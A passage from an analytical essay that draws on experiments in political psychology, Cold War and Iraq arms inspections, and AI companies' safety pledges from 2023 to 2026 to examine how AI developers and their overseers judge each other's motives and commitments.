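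Without the chance of a $12 bonus, participants rated the other party's motives at 5.27 for hate and 3.89 for love. With it, the ratings were 4.35 and 4.70, reversing the usual pattern, which the paper's title names as a cause of intractable conflict.

The result is hard to interpret because the bonus rewarded people for predicting how their opponents describe themselves. Someone who believes the other party's members are motivated by hatred can still guess that they won't say so. The bonus group's ratings were also close to those participants gave their own parties (4.66 for love and 4.09 for hate). This could mean that the group had become accurate, or only that they had assumed the other side would answer as they did.

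Some results suggest that the bonus group really did change their minds. They were more optimistic about reaching political agreements (3.52 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.14) and a little less inclined to think that members of the other party could never change. But they were not significantly more willing to negotiate, or more likely to believe that both parties could gain from a settlement. Waytz and colleagues add that money might work less well in a violent conflict.

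An overseer using this idea should reward its analysts for predicting what a developer will do, such as whether it will publish an unfavourable test result. Skill at predicting how a developer describes itself is of little use, because even a hostile developer would say it cares.

### Offers from an opponent

Suspicion of motives can also spoil an otherwise acceptable offer. People think less of a proposal because the other side made it, a tendency that the psychologists Lee Ross and Constance Stillinger named reactive devaluation in the late 1980s. In a survey in California, Stillinger and colleagues described a plan for deep cuts in American and Soviet nuclear weapons to passers-by and varied only the supposed author. When they attributed it to President Reagan, 90 per cent thought it favoured the United States or treated both countries evenly. The figure was 80 per cent when they attributed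 it to unnamed policy analysts and 44 per cent when they attributed it to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

In *Reactive Devaluation of an "Israeli" vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal* (Maoz, Ward, Katz and Ross, 2002), Israeli Jews rated a real peace proposal from their own government less favourably when they believed it came from the Palestinians.

Some of this is sensible. Gorbachev knew more about Soviet forces than a pedestrian did, so a plan he liked might have contained a catch. A regulator has the same reason to scrutinize a testing standard drafted by the company that must meet it. But the reaction in another of Ross and Stillinger's studies is harder to justify this way. Stanford students were demanding that the university sell its investments linked to apartheid South Africa, and they compared two compromise plans. They tended to think less of whichever plan they believed the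 university was about to adopt, even though they could read both plans and learned nothing new from the university's choice about what either would do.

The students may instead have taken the university's willingness to make a concession as a sign that it was giving up little (a low C, in the terms used earlier). Overseers could likewise infer that a developer that agrees quickly to outside testing has nothing to lose, and they might give more credit to one that grants the same access only after holding out for months.

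The arms survey also suggests a simple remedy, since the unnamed analysts' version did nearly as well as Reagan's. Developers and overseers who want a proposal judged on its contents can ask a third party to draft it, if they can find one that neither side regards as the other's ally.

Making decisions in groups does not seem to correct reactive devaluation. In three large experiments on this and two related biases, Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues (2022, *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision-Making*) found that groups were just as susceptible as individuals. Having a leader made no significant difference, and diverse groups were about as susceptible as uniform ones.

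### Taking the other side's point of view

Butterfield argued that people cannot feel the other side's fear. One possible remedy is to ask them to imagine it, which psychologists call perspective-taking. American presidents have recommended it too, and JOP Blog's *Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes* quotes Joe Biden's inaugural appeal to "stand in the other person's shoes".

Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024), in *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*, tested perspective taking as a remedy through parallel survey experiments in the United States and China. They found that members of the public in both countries thought as the security dilemma describes, and that the pattern was stronger among Chinese respondents. Asking people to take the other country's perspective changed their policy preferences, but often towards escalation and away from cooperation.

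Kertzer and colleagues found that imagining how an opponent sees the world can backfire when people perceive a threat to their identity and goals. A regulator who tries to see a release decision from a developer's perspective might come to understand its fear of losing secrets. Or she might picture a firm that is racing its rivals and would sign anything to win her approval, and tighten the rules. The result depends on what she already believed about the developer.

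Telling people about the security dilemma may not help either. Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is the Security Dilemma?*, surveyed Americans and Chinese in early 2020 and mid-2023. They prompted respondents to think about four things that scholars expect to ease the dilemma: trade between the countries, nuclear weapons, the ability to tell offensive arms from defensive ones, and the fact that each side's fear mirrors the other's. None of these prompts readily reduced respondents' sense of threat.

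An American experiment, which its researchers describe on the JOP Blog, had a milder outcome. Asking people to take a foreign leader's perspective before they gave their views on international cooperation changed little for many of them. The views that shifted were mainly those of independents and moderate Republicans.

Abbe (2026), in a monograph on competition between the United States and China, concludes that perspective-taking is necessary but not safe to rely on alone. American observers tend to fill gaps with their own assumptions, while Chinese observers tend to see an adversary. Abbe therefore recommends a broader effort to train people who can anticipate Chinese decisions.

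These findings are compatible with the effect of the $12 bonus, even though Waytz and colleagues thought the bonus might work by making people try harder to see the other side's view. The bonus gave people an outside standard to meet, however imperfect, and the questions were about motives. The experiments in China and the United States offered no reward for being right and asked about policy, and a person can understand a rival's motives better and still want a larger navy.

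### How people read a costly signal

A developer or overseer that can't count on sympathy may hope that its sacrifices will persuade the other side. Quek's survey experiment on the four kinds of costly signal, introduced earlier, partly tests this. The average ratings of the threat's credibility, on a scale from 0 to 6, were as follows:

| Kind of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
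| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

For the first three kinds of cost, people believed a sender who made a small sacrifice slightly less than one who made none. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, but Quek notes that they fit an older conjecture that a half-hearted signal reveals a lack of resolve. Quek claims in the abstract that every kind of cost can improve credibility when it is high, but for instalments the difference between 4.00 and 4.35 was not statistically significant. People apparently discount payments that the sender has only promised to make.

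Credibility rose most steeply for reducible costs, the only kind that helped at a low cost. But all four signals in the first column cost nothing, and their ratings still range from 3.11 to 4.45, so the wording of the description alone moved ratings by 1.34 points. Raising the cost to 10 added less than that for every kind except reducible costs. At a cost of 10, reducible costs and tied hands scored almost the same, and at a cost of 2, tied hands scored slightly higher. Much of the steeper rise for reducible costs is due to their low starting point. The experiment therefore gives only modest support for asking developers to post a refundable deposit instead of making a public promise.

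It also concerned threats. A country that spends money to threaten war shows that it is willing to fight, whereas a developer that gives up sales to keep a safety pledge is trying to show restraint, which people may find harder to believe. In a survey experiment on a representative sample of Americans, Kim (2022, *Quick on the Draw*) found that respondents took other states' aggressive acts as evidence of deep hostility but were sceptical of conciliatory ones.

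The sender of a costly signal is likely to overestimate its effect. *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (Quek 2016) reports earlier experiments, run online and in a laboratory, in which people played the two sides of a dispute. Players randomly given high resolve were more likely to pay for a costly signal, as the theory predicts, but the players who received it were no more likely to back down than those who received a free threat. A developer that cancels a launch could make the same mistake, expecting the overseer to relax because it knows what it gave up, and then taking continued demands as proof that nothing will ever satisfy the overseer.

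Signals do sometimes persuade their receivers. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) put a similar problem to members of the Israeli parliament and to the public, and found that both signals they tested increased belief in a country's resolve in both groups. Among the politicians, the size of the effect depended more on general outlook on foreign policy than on military or political experience. A company's safety pledge might similarly convince officials who already favour light regulation more than those who do not.

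Most judgments about an opponent's motives are made in meetings, which seem to slow learning. In *Diplomacy by Committee*, a large experiment by Wayne, Mukaigawara and colleagues (2025), groups began with a higher estimate of an adversary's resolve than individuals did and changed it less when new information arrived. If agencies and company boards behave similarly, their first serious encounter will affect their judgments of each other more than the costly signals that follow.

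### When a requirement looks like distrust

Overseers also send signals, sometimes unintentionally. In *The Hidden Costs of Control*, Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld (2006) showed how a minimum requirement can reduce the effort it is meant to secure. They paired students in Zurich as principals and agents. The agent had 120 points and chose how many to give the principal, who received twice that number. Before the agent chose, the principal could set a minimum or leave the agent free to give any amount. Under standard theory, a minimum could only help, because a selfish agent would give nothing without one.

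When principals could impose a minimum of 5 points, agents gave about 25 on average if the principal left them free and about 12 if the principal imposed it. With a minimum of 10, the averages were about 23 and 17.5. With a minimum of 20, they were nearly equal, because agents would have given close to that amount anyway. Many agents took the minimum as a sign that the principal did not trust them. When the experimenters set the same minimum, so that it was not a sign of distrust, agents gave considerably more than when the principal had chosen it.

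*Hidden costs of control: four repetitions and an extension* (Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner, 2012) repeated the treatments with minimums of 5 and 10 on 476 students. Control again discouraged some voluntary effort, but the effect was smaller and usually did not outweigh what the principal gained from the minimum. The repetitions are therefore relevant whenever the original result is cited as proof that regulation backfires.

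Whether a minimum requirement helps on balance depends on how many developers would have tested willingly. Suppose half of all developers would run no safety tests unless forced to and half would willingly run 24. A rule that requires 10 tests brings the first group up to 10, but the second group resents it and drops to 16, so the average rises from 12 to 13. If three quarters of developers belong to the willing group, the same rule lowers the average from 18 to 14.5. An overseer might still want the rule in the second case, since a single developer that tests nothing may do more damage than several that test a little less.

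*Legitimacy of Control* (Schnedler and Vadovic, 2011) found that agents reacted less negatively to a required minimum when it did not single out a particular agent, or when it protected something that already belonged to the principal. By analogy, a developer should resent an industry-wide testing law less than a demand addressed to it alone. But these experiments used anonymous students and small sums of money. A company's testing budget depends on customers, investors and lawyers, who may not care whether the regulator has offended anyone.

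### From the public to officials and companies

It is reasonable to expect some motive attribution asymmetry and reactive devaluation among officials and executives, even though nearly all the participants in these experiments were students or members of the public. Sceptics often object that people with real responsibilities think differently, but Kertzer (2022), in *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior*, compared 162 pairs of experimental results from political elites and ordinary citizens and found that political scientists had overstated the gap between the two groups' decisions. The comparison does not show how strong either effect is among officials and executives.

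Professional life might even add to the problem. In experiments in the United States and China, Pomeroy found in *The Damocles Delusion* that feeling their own state was powerful made people see larger threats, apparently because it led them to trust their intuition. A survey of Russian elites and the records of American policymakers in the Cold War also supported this. Large AI companies and governments both have reason to feel powerful. Haste may matter as well. Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer found in *Shooting from the Hip* that quick, intuitive thinking favours retaliation and the deterrence model, while careful thought tends towards diplomacy.

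Other features of the relationship should make it easier. Staff at AI companies and testing institutes often have similar training and sometimes move from one to the other. They meet repeatedly, keep written records and are not in a violent conflict. The suspicion may also be of a different kind, since a regulator is more likely to accuse a company of greed than of hatred, and a company is more likely to accuse a regulator of ignorance or political ambition. The ratings that Waytz and colleagues used did not measure such beliefs.

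A direct study would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could describe several real decisions, such as a delayed release or a demand for more access, and ask developers and overseers to rate the same list of motives for their own side and the other. Comparing how each group rates the other with how the other rates itself would show where they differ, as in the table of Israeli and Palestinian answers. Researchers could then ask each side to predict the other's next decisions and check which view of the other's motives gave better predictions.

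### Language models in the roles of developer and regulator

Without such a study, some researchers have used language models to play the roles. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) set up a game between developers, regulators and users. Developers can build safely or cut corners, regulators can enforce the rules or neglect them, and users decide whether to trust the product. The researchers varied the payoffs and the regulatory scenario, compared single games with repeated ones, and gave the models personality traits in some runs.

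The language models trusted less and defected more than the players in standard game theory. When users trusted unconditionally, rewarding regulators effectively promoted good regulation. Making users' trust conditional could cause cooperation to deteriorate, whereas in some of the evolutionary models discussed earlier, vigilant customers keep developers honest. But the level of trust also depended on which language model the researchers used.

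That dependence is a good reason not to treat the choices as evidence about people. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), a related project led by Buscemi, outcomes in well-known games varied with the model, the personality it was told to adopt, and the language of the instructions. If translating a game changes who cooperates, a pessimistic result may reflect the prompt. Running one model a thousand times does not solve this, because a thousand answers from one system are not a sample of a thousand regulators. The model also has no career to protect, and its training data probably contain many accounts of the same games and much commentary on whether regulators can be trusted.

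Comparisons with real experts are more informative. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) had 214 national security experts play through a fictional crisis between the United States and China and gave language models the same scenario. The experts and models agreed considerably in broad terms but differed significantly in individual actions, and the models could be more aggressive. An overseer choosing how to answer a refusal needs to know about individual actions, so simulations with language models are better suited to finding flaws in a game's design before people play it, or to predicting how AI agents would behave if a regulator or company let them negotiate on its behalf.

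## Arms inspections: the INF Treaty and Iraq

The United States distrusted both the Soviet Union and Iraq when weapons inspections began in those countries. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, American and Soviet teams inspected each other's missile sites while American officials gradually came to think better of the Soviet leadership. In Iraq, UN teams searched for weapons that Saddam Hussein had already destroyed, but American officials remained convinced that he was hiding them.

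### What the treaty banned and how each side checked

The INF Treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles, nuclear and conventional, with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres, but allowed missiles launched from aircraft and ships. By the deadline of 1 June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 of them and the United States 846. They included 654 Soviet SS-20s, the mobile missiles that had most alarmed NATO, and 234 American Pershing IIs, according to International Information Programs, a US government information service.

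Verification began when the two sides exchanged lists of their missiles, launchers and bases. Inspectors visited the sites in the summer of 1988 to check the lists. Other teams then watched crews destroy the missiles and confirmed that the bases no longer operated them. Each country could also demand up to 185 short-notice visits to listed sites: 20 a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five.

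None of this would reveal an undeclared base, so both sides also relied on satellites. To make satellite monitoring easier, the treaty provided for opening the roofs of shelters that housed permitted long-range mobile missiles.

Satellites could not see into a closed railway car, so the United States stationed up to 30 inspectors outside a factory gate at Votkinsk in Russia, and the Soviet Union did the same at Magna in Utah. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the inspectors checked vehicles as they left. Votkinsk had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and still made a missile that the treaty allowed. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) describes an American sensor that could show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of a permitted one.

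A secret missile force would have had to escape all these checks for years. If four independent checks each had a 30 per cent chance of detecting it, the force would have a 24 per cent chance of escaping all four.

### How American officials read Gorbachev

Mikhail Gorbachev's first offers persuaded few people in Washington. In April 1985, a month after taking office, he froze the deployment of SS-20s in Europe, and the Reagan administration replied that this would preserve a Soviet lead. In August he stopped nuclear tests. American officials pointed out that the Soviet Union had just completed a series of tests, and they remained unimpressed even though he continued the moratorium for eighteen months while the United States kept testing. His January 1986 plan to abolish nuclear weapons by 2000 interested Reagan, but most of Reagan's advisers thought it was propaganda.

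Gorbachev's next concessions were bigger. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, he agreed to remove all intermediate-range missiles from Europe, but only if Reagan accepted limits on his planned missile defences. In February 1987 he dropped that condition, and in July he gave up the missiles he had wanted to keep in Asia. He had now accepted roughly what Reagan had proposed in 1981, along with American inspectors at a Soviet missile plant.

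Secretary of State George Shultz saw a real change in Soviet policy. Others credited the American missiles that NATO had been deploying since 1983. If they were right, the concession was a response to pressure and poor evidence of goodwill. Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger warned that without those missiles Western Europe would be more exposed to the larger Soviet army.

In February 1988 Gorbachev announced a date for starting to withdraw from Afghanistan, a step that Robert Gates, the CIA's deputy director, had doubted he would take. In Moscow that May, Reagan said that his phrase "evil empire" belonged to another era. In December Gorbachev promised the UN that he would cut 500,000 troops and 10,000 tanks without asking for anything in return. Yet in January 1989 Brent Scowcroft, the new national security adviser, said that the Cold War was not over and suspected Gorbachev of trying to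 divide the Western alliance. By then American inspectors had been at the Votkinsk factory for six months. They could confirm what left it, but Scowcroft's doubts were about what Gorbachev would do next.

Kydd argues that Gorbachev succeeded only when he sent costly signals, such as withdrawing from Afghanistan and then from Eastern Europe. Bowen (2021), in *Getting Your Message Across*, instead proposes that policymakers believe a signal when the leaders who send it put their own political position at risk. He tests this on nine cases of Soviet reassurance.

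The rival explanation is that the Soviet Union could no longer afford the Cold War. Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) complained that scholars had built dozens of complex models of how ideas changed Soviet policy but only a few simple accounts of its economic incentives. They argued that economic decline made retrenchment attractive whatever Gorbachev believed.

If they are right, the concessions were weaker evidence of good intentions than Kydd supposes. Suppose that 90 per cent of benign Soviet leaderships would have left Afghanistan, compared with 30 per cent of hostile ones in a healthy economy. Leaving would then triple the odds that the leadership was benign. If a failing economy raised the hostile share to 75 per cent, leaving would increase those odds by only a fifth. But a shortage of money explains buying fewer missiles better than it explains letting foreigners watch a factory gate.

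Scholars also disagree about how far leaders' beliefs changed. *Power, interests and trust* (Forsberg, 1999) argues that the end of the Cold War can be told as a story of growing trust. The chapter *The End of the Cold War* examines whether leaders became confident of each other's intentions or remained uncertain. The treaty is compatible with either answer, because verification allowed the two sides to disarm before they had decided whether to trust each other.

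Trust did grow among some of the inspectors. George Connell, a Marine colonel and one of the first American commanders at Votkinsk, told The Moscow Times (2012) that he still respected the Soviet rocket officers he had worked with. Such recollections come from people who had made the arrangement work, so they are weak evidence of opinion in Washington or Moscow.

### The end of the treaty

Inspections ended in 2001, thirteen years after the treaty took effect, but the ban remained in force. In July 2014 the United States accused Russia of violating it with a ground-launched cruise missile, later identified as the 9M729. Russia denied this and made its own accusations, including that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles. The United States denied that they could.

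American officials said that Russia had tested the missile beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for some missiles, and then over shorter distances from a mobile one. Together, they said, the tests produced a mobile missile with a range the treaty banned. In January 2019 Russia displayed the missile's canister and launcher in Moscow and gave its range as 480 kilometres. The United States did not attend, saying that nobody could judge a missile's range by looking at it. It withdrew from the treaty that August.

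The old inspections might not have settled this dispute. They were good at counting missiles of known types at listed sites, but the argument was about how far a new missile could fly. A renewed agreement would have needed a range test that both sides accepted.

### Iraq's missing weapons

In April 1991, after the Gulf War, a UN resolution required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its nuclear weapons programme and its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. Iraq declared some missiles and chemical weapons and hid much of the rest. When the inspectors proved more thorough than expected, Saddam ordered his son-in-law Husayn Kamil to destroy large numbers of undeclared weapons in secret. The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion, found that Iraq had failed to document the destruction. One of Saddam's advisers compared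 the harm this did to Iraq with the harm done by invading Kuwait.

In August 1995 Kamil fled to Jordan. Officials feared what he would reveal, so they burned about a quarter of a hidden archive of weapons documents, moved the rest to his chicken farm, and took the chief UN inspector to see it so that Kamil would get the blame. Inspectors noticed pebbles in the dust on the boxes, as though somebody had just thrown dirt over them. Iraq regarded the handover as a gesture of goodwill, but the inspectors took it as proof that the highest levels of the regime had deceived them, and they began to search senior officials' premises for documents.

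In *Cheater's Dilemma*, Braut-Hegghammer (2020) describes how Iraq had become trapped by its past cheating. Further revelations made the UN unlikely to lift its economic sanctions, but continued denial also kept them in place. Saddam also had trouble controlling his subordinates. Iraqi officials still acted as if they had something to hide after he ordered full cooperation in August 1995, according to the Belfer Center's summary of a seminar by Braut-Hegghammer, also titled *Cheater's Dilemma*.

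Coe and Vaynman reject a common explanation for the evasions, that Saddam wanted Iran to think he still had the weapons. They cite research by Gregory Koblentz that found no evidence for it and much against it. After his capture, Saddam told an FBI interviewer that he had kept inspectors out mainly because they would have shown the Iranians where to do the most damage. That sounds more like protecting military secrets than bluffing, although his lack of chemical weapons was also a weakness he might have wanted to hide.

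Inspectors left Iraq in 1998, before American and British air strikes, and returned in November 2002, with Iraq under threat of invasion. In December Saddam told senior officials to cooperate completely, and even to show the inspectors battle plans if they asked. By 18 March 2003 the UN's inspection commission had carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, including 88 it had never visited before. It found a type of missile with a range somewhat above the legal limit, and Iraq began to destroy these missiles. The commission had found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons when the invasion began on 20 March.

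By Bayes' rule, finding no weapons is evidence that there are none if a search would probably have found them, although Secretary of Defense Donald Rumsfeld liked to say that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Suppose an official thought there was a 90 per cent chance that Iraq had stockpiles, and an 80 per cent chance that inspectors would find them if they existed. If the inspectors found nothing, the official should lower the estimated chance that Iraq had stockpiles from 90 to 64 per cent. If the official thought Iraq hid things so well that inspectors had only a 10 per cent chance of finding them, the estimate should fall only to 89 per cent.

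This low opinion of inspections had some basis. American intelligence had missed the extent of Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991, and most of Iraq's biological programme remained hidden for years after the war. But Coe and Vaynman argue that the agencies' 2002 conclusion that Iraq was still pursuing the weapons rested almost entirely on presumption.

Iraq's efforts to comply could look like concealment. In a speech to the UN in February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell cited an intercepted order to "remove" mentions of nerve agents as proof of obstruction. Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Details Hussein's Pre-Invasion Efforts* recounts a later Pentagon finding that Powell and the intelligence agencies had misread a military effort to clear out leftovers. The inspectors couldn't settle the matter because records from 1991 were missing. Iraq couldn't show what had happened to weapons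 it was known to have made, and by then its claims had little credibility.

A CIA review of January 2006, which the National Security Archive (2012) obtained, faulted analysts for failing to see Iraq's behaviour "through an Iraqi prism". According to a passage quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Can lessons from Iraq be applied to US-Iran tensions?*, they concentrated on the hunt for weapons and less on what "a paranoid dictatorship" would most want to protect. They had better grounds for distrusting Saddam Hussein's intentions. The Iraq Survey Group concluded, largely from the testimony of former officials, that he meant to resume the weapons programmes once sanctions ended.

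### The transparency-security trade-off

Coe and Vaynman explain both cases with a model in which one state might arm in secret and another wants to check. The two can agree that the first will not arm and that the second will offer it better terms in return. The first state keeps the agreement if the risk of losing those terms outweighs the attraction of cheating. Leaving out their discounting of future payoffs, the condition is:

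(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in one period, in which case the new weapons become known, and τ is the chance that monitors detect an effort that hasn't yet succeeded. S is the most the other state can offer as a reward for compliance, G is what the weapons would be worth compared with being caught, and k is the cost of trying to build them.

Suppose S = 20, G = 50 and k = 2. If λ is 0.2, the agreement needs a detection rate of at least 0.25. If the state has the expertise to arm quickly, so that λ is 0.4, the required rate rises to 0.83. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. Satellites and spies alone are sometimes enough to meet it. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections, since a battleship took years to build and was visible in the dockyard.

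If satellites and spies are not enough, the first state has to admit inspectors, who may also learn where its defences are weak. The more they learn, the better the second state would do in a war or an arms race, until it would rather use the information than keep the agreement. Access therefore has a maximum, which Coe and Vaynman call the security requirement. If the agreement becomes unsafe above a detection rate of 0.6, for example, a state that arms slowly can agree to any rate between 0.25 and 0.6. For the state that arms quickly, no level of access satisfies both requirements.

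If inspectors could not expose other secrets, some agreement would always be possible in the model, however tempting it was to cheat, because the inspected state could allow more inspection. The obstacle is therefore what the inspecting state might do with what it learns. Even a state with no forbidden weapons can have good reason to refuse inspections. In the early 1930s, for example, the British Admiralty opposed them because they would have shown how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

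The INF negotiations fit the model well. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they could not accept such inspections at their own sites either. In the second round, the United States asked for close monitoring of a single production site, with a sensor at its gate. The Soviet leadership meanwhile concluded that its generals were resisting inspection mostly to hide waste and incompetence. The new inspections could miss some violations, but both sides thought them good enough to deter cheating and safe enough to accept.

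The trade-off may have depended on trust, though. If Gorbachev had come to think an American attack less likely, the same inspections would have looked less dangerous to him. Growing trust could then have been a cause of verification as well as a result of it.

In Iraq, the two requirements conflicted far more sharply. Saddam lived in palaces large enough to hide weapons work, and the security office that had concealed the weapons programmes also protected him from assassination. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Coe and Vaynman point out that Iraq obstructed inspectors almost exclusively at sites connected with the regime's security. American leaders mostly took the obstruction as proof of hidden weapons.

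Coe and Vaynman conclude that the war would not have happened without the trade-off, but their evidence cannot establish this. In 1991 Iraq was hiding weapons in order to keep them, and palace security had little to do with it. The reward for disarming was also doubtful. *Sanctions with Inspectors* argues that the chief obstacle to full transparency was convincing Baghdad that the United States would ever let sanctions end. In the model's terms, S was close to zero.

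Whether an inspection could have prevented the invasion also depends on why the United States invaded. Stieb (2023), in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?*, divides scholars into two schools. The security school stresses fear of the weapons and of Iraq's links to terrorists, while the hegemony school stresses the wish to preserve and extend American dominance. If the hegemony school is right, better inspections would have removed a justification for the war but not its main cause.

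### Why software is harder to inspect than missiles

AI developers and their overseers face both requirements, but much of what made the INF Treaty workable was peculiar to missiles.

SS-20 missiles were large, and each one had to be built in a known factory. A developer can copy a model's weights in minutes and move them without passing an inspector at a gate. A destroyed missile is gone for good, but a developer can't prove that no other copies of a model exist by deleting one file. A developer that says it has destroyed a dangerous model is therefore in much the same position as Iraq after the summer of 1991, even if it kept better records than Iraq did.

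Most missiles have no civilian use, but the same AI model can help a hospital write software and help an attacker break into it. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, examine how this overlap affects arms control. It makes violations harder to distinguish from ordinary business and spreads inspections across sites full of unrelated secrets. Coe and Vaynman similarly compare warships with cyber weapons, and expect warships to be easier to limit without inspections.

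A missile's range stays roughly the same after a test unless somebody rebuilds the missile, but further training or new tools can change what an AI model does. The closest parallel to a missile is the hardware that models run on, because large data centres take time to build and inspectors can count the chips inside them. Inspectors could learn from this how much computing power a developer had, but not what the developer was running.

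## Safety pledges by AI companies, 2023 to 2026

Overseers who cannot see what a developer is running have mostly had to judge it by its promises and when it releases its products. In October 2023, Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner proposed a way to do this in *Decoding Intentions*, the CSET brief cited earlier for its examples of costly signals. One of its case studies compared how OpenAI and Anthropic had released their language models.

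### Release dates as signals

OpenAI tested GPT-4 for months before releasing it in March 2023, and published a system card describing the model's dangers. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner accepted this as a signal of concern for safety, but thought it was overshadowed by OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT four months earlier, which had led rivals to rush out their own chatbots. Anthropic had held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company released a comparable one. They classed this as an instalment cost, because Anthropic gave up revenue for as long as it waited. Hardly anyone noticed, however, because the company had explained the delay in the middle of a long document on its website.

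The comparison favours Anthropic, but less than it first appears to, because a company might also delay a chatbot if the product is unfinished or if it lacks the computers to serve many customers. If 60 per cent of benign companies and 30 per cent of hostile ones would have waited, the delay doubles the odds that Anthropic was benign. OpenAI defended early release by arguing that society adapts better to AI introduced in stages. An overseer who finds that plausible should expect that many benign companies would also have launched ChatGPT. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* adds that some signals are unintentional and that companies may think about costs differently from governments.

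Toner was also a member of OpenAI's board, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, objected to her part in the brief. In an email seen by The New York Times and summarised by Futurism, Altman reprimanded Toner and said the brief put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company over a data breach. Toner reportedly told the board that she had been writing for academics and wished she had phrased things better.

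On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. He returned within five days, and Toner left the board. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* relays a New Yorker report, based on one source, that Altman had set directors against each other to force Toner out over the paper. Toner later made a similar accusation in the interview covered by Hetzner (2024) in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, and complained that the board had learned about ChatGPT on Twitter. But she said the quarrel over the paper took place in late October, when directors were already discussing whether to dismiss Altman.

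Altman said in March 2024 that he had believed a former board member was harming OpenAI, and that he should have handled it with more grace. A law firm's review for the company attributed his dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to worries about product safety. Willison (2023) noted a New York Times report that directors had been at odds for over a year, partly over who should fill empty seats. It is well established that Altman objected to the paper, and plausible that he campaigned against Toner, but nobody has shown that the paper caused his dismissal.

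Most companies would not let a director embarrass them by praising a rival's safety record in public, so overseers might have given OpenAI credit for tolerating Toner. OpenAI lost most of that credit when Altman reprimanded her. He may still have been right that a director owes the company more care during an investigation.

### The promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised to pause training or delay release whenever its models' capabilities grew faster than its ability to make them safe. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels and required the next level up for any model that crossed a given capability threshold. Anthropic described the second and third levels in detail and left the higher ones for later.

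Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, explained the reasoning in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. A developer chooses a tripwire, such as a model's ability to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. It then promises to release any model with that ability only in forms that a determined user cannot use to make such a weapon, and to secure the weights so that terrorists are very unlikely to steal them. If the developer cannot do both, it should not release or even store the model. Because tests are imprecise, it should act when a model gets close to the tripwire.

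The promise appealed to people who disagreed about the danger. Those who thought dangerous models would arrive soon could expect safeguards soon, while sceptics would be agreeing to little more than some testing. Google DeepMind and OpenAI published similar frameworks, although Google's allowed "additional protocols" instead of a pause.

The pledges depended heavily on tests of whether a model had reached the tripwire. Nobody can run the ideal experiment, in which novices would try to make and release a weapon with a model's help, so developers mostly used easier substitutes, such as questions about biology. A model that fails these is probably harmless, but one that passes may still be useless to a novice in a laboratory. A clean result from the inspections discussed earlier can likewise be reliable even when an alarm is not. Once models started to pass the easier tests, developers could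 no longer tell from the results whether the models had reached the tripwire.

### Version 3.0

Anthropic removed the pledge on 24 February 2026, the same week as the Pentagon's ultimatum to it. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the results did not show that the risk was high either, even with those of a long laboratory trial. The company had introduced the third level of safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution, and more than two years of pledges had not produced the government action it had hoped for. It also thought that a single company might find it impossible to implement the higher levels alone, and cited a RAND report that describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

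Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives competition as the main reason for the change. If one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Futurism).

Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, had joined the company full-time in January 2025 and led the rewriting. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, adds that if Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, its policy would require a ruinous slowdown. He felt enormous pressure to find that models fell short of the thresholds and that safeguards were on track. He does not think the company made any unreasonable calls. Still, when a company runs the tests that trigger its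 own pledge, the more it would lose by keeping the pledge, the less an overseer can rely on the tests.

Anthropic has kept part of its earlier promise. It says it will delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all such competitors are containing catastrophic risk and its own safeguards fall short of theirs. It admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition holds. Its third-level safeguards remain in force. It now publishes a list of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks from its models. It has promised outside review of those reports in some circumstances.

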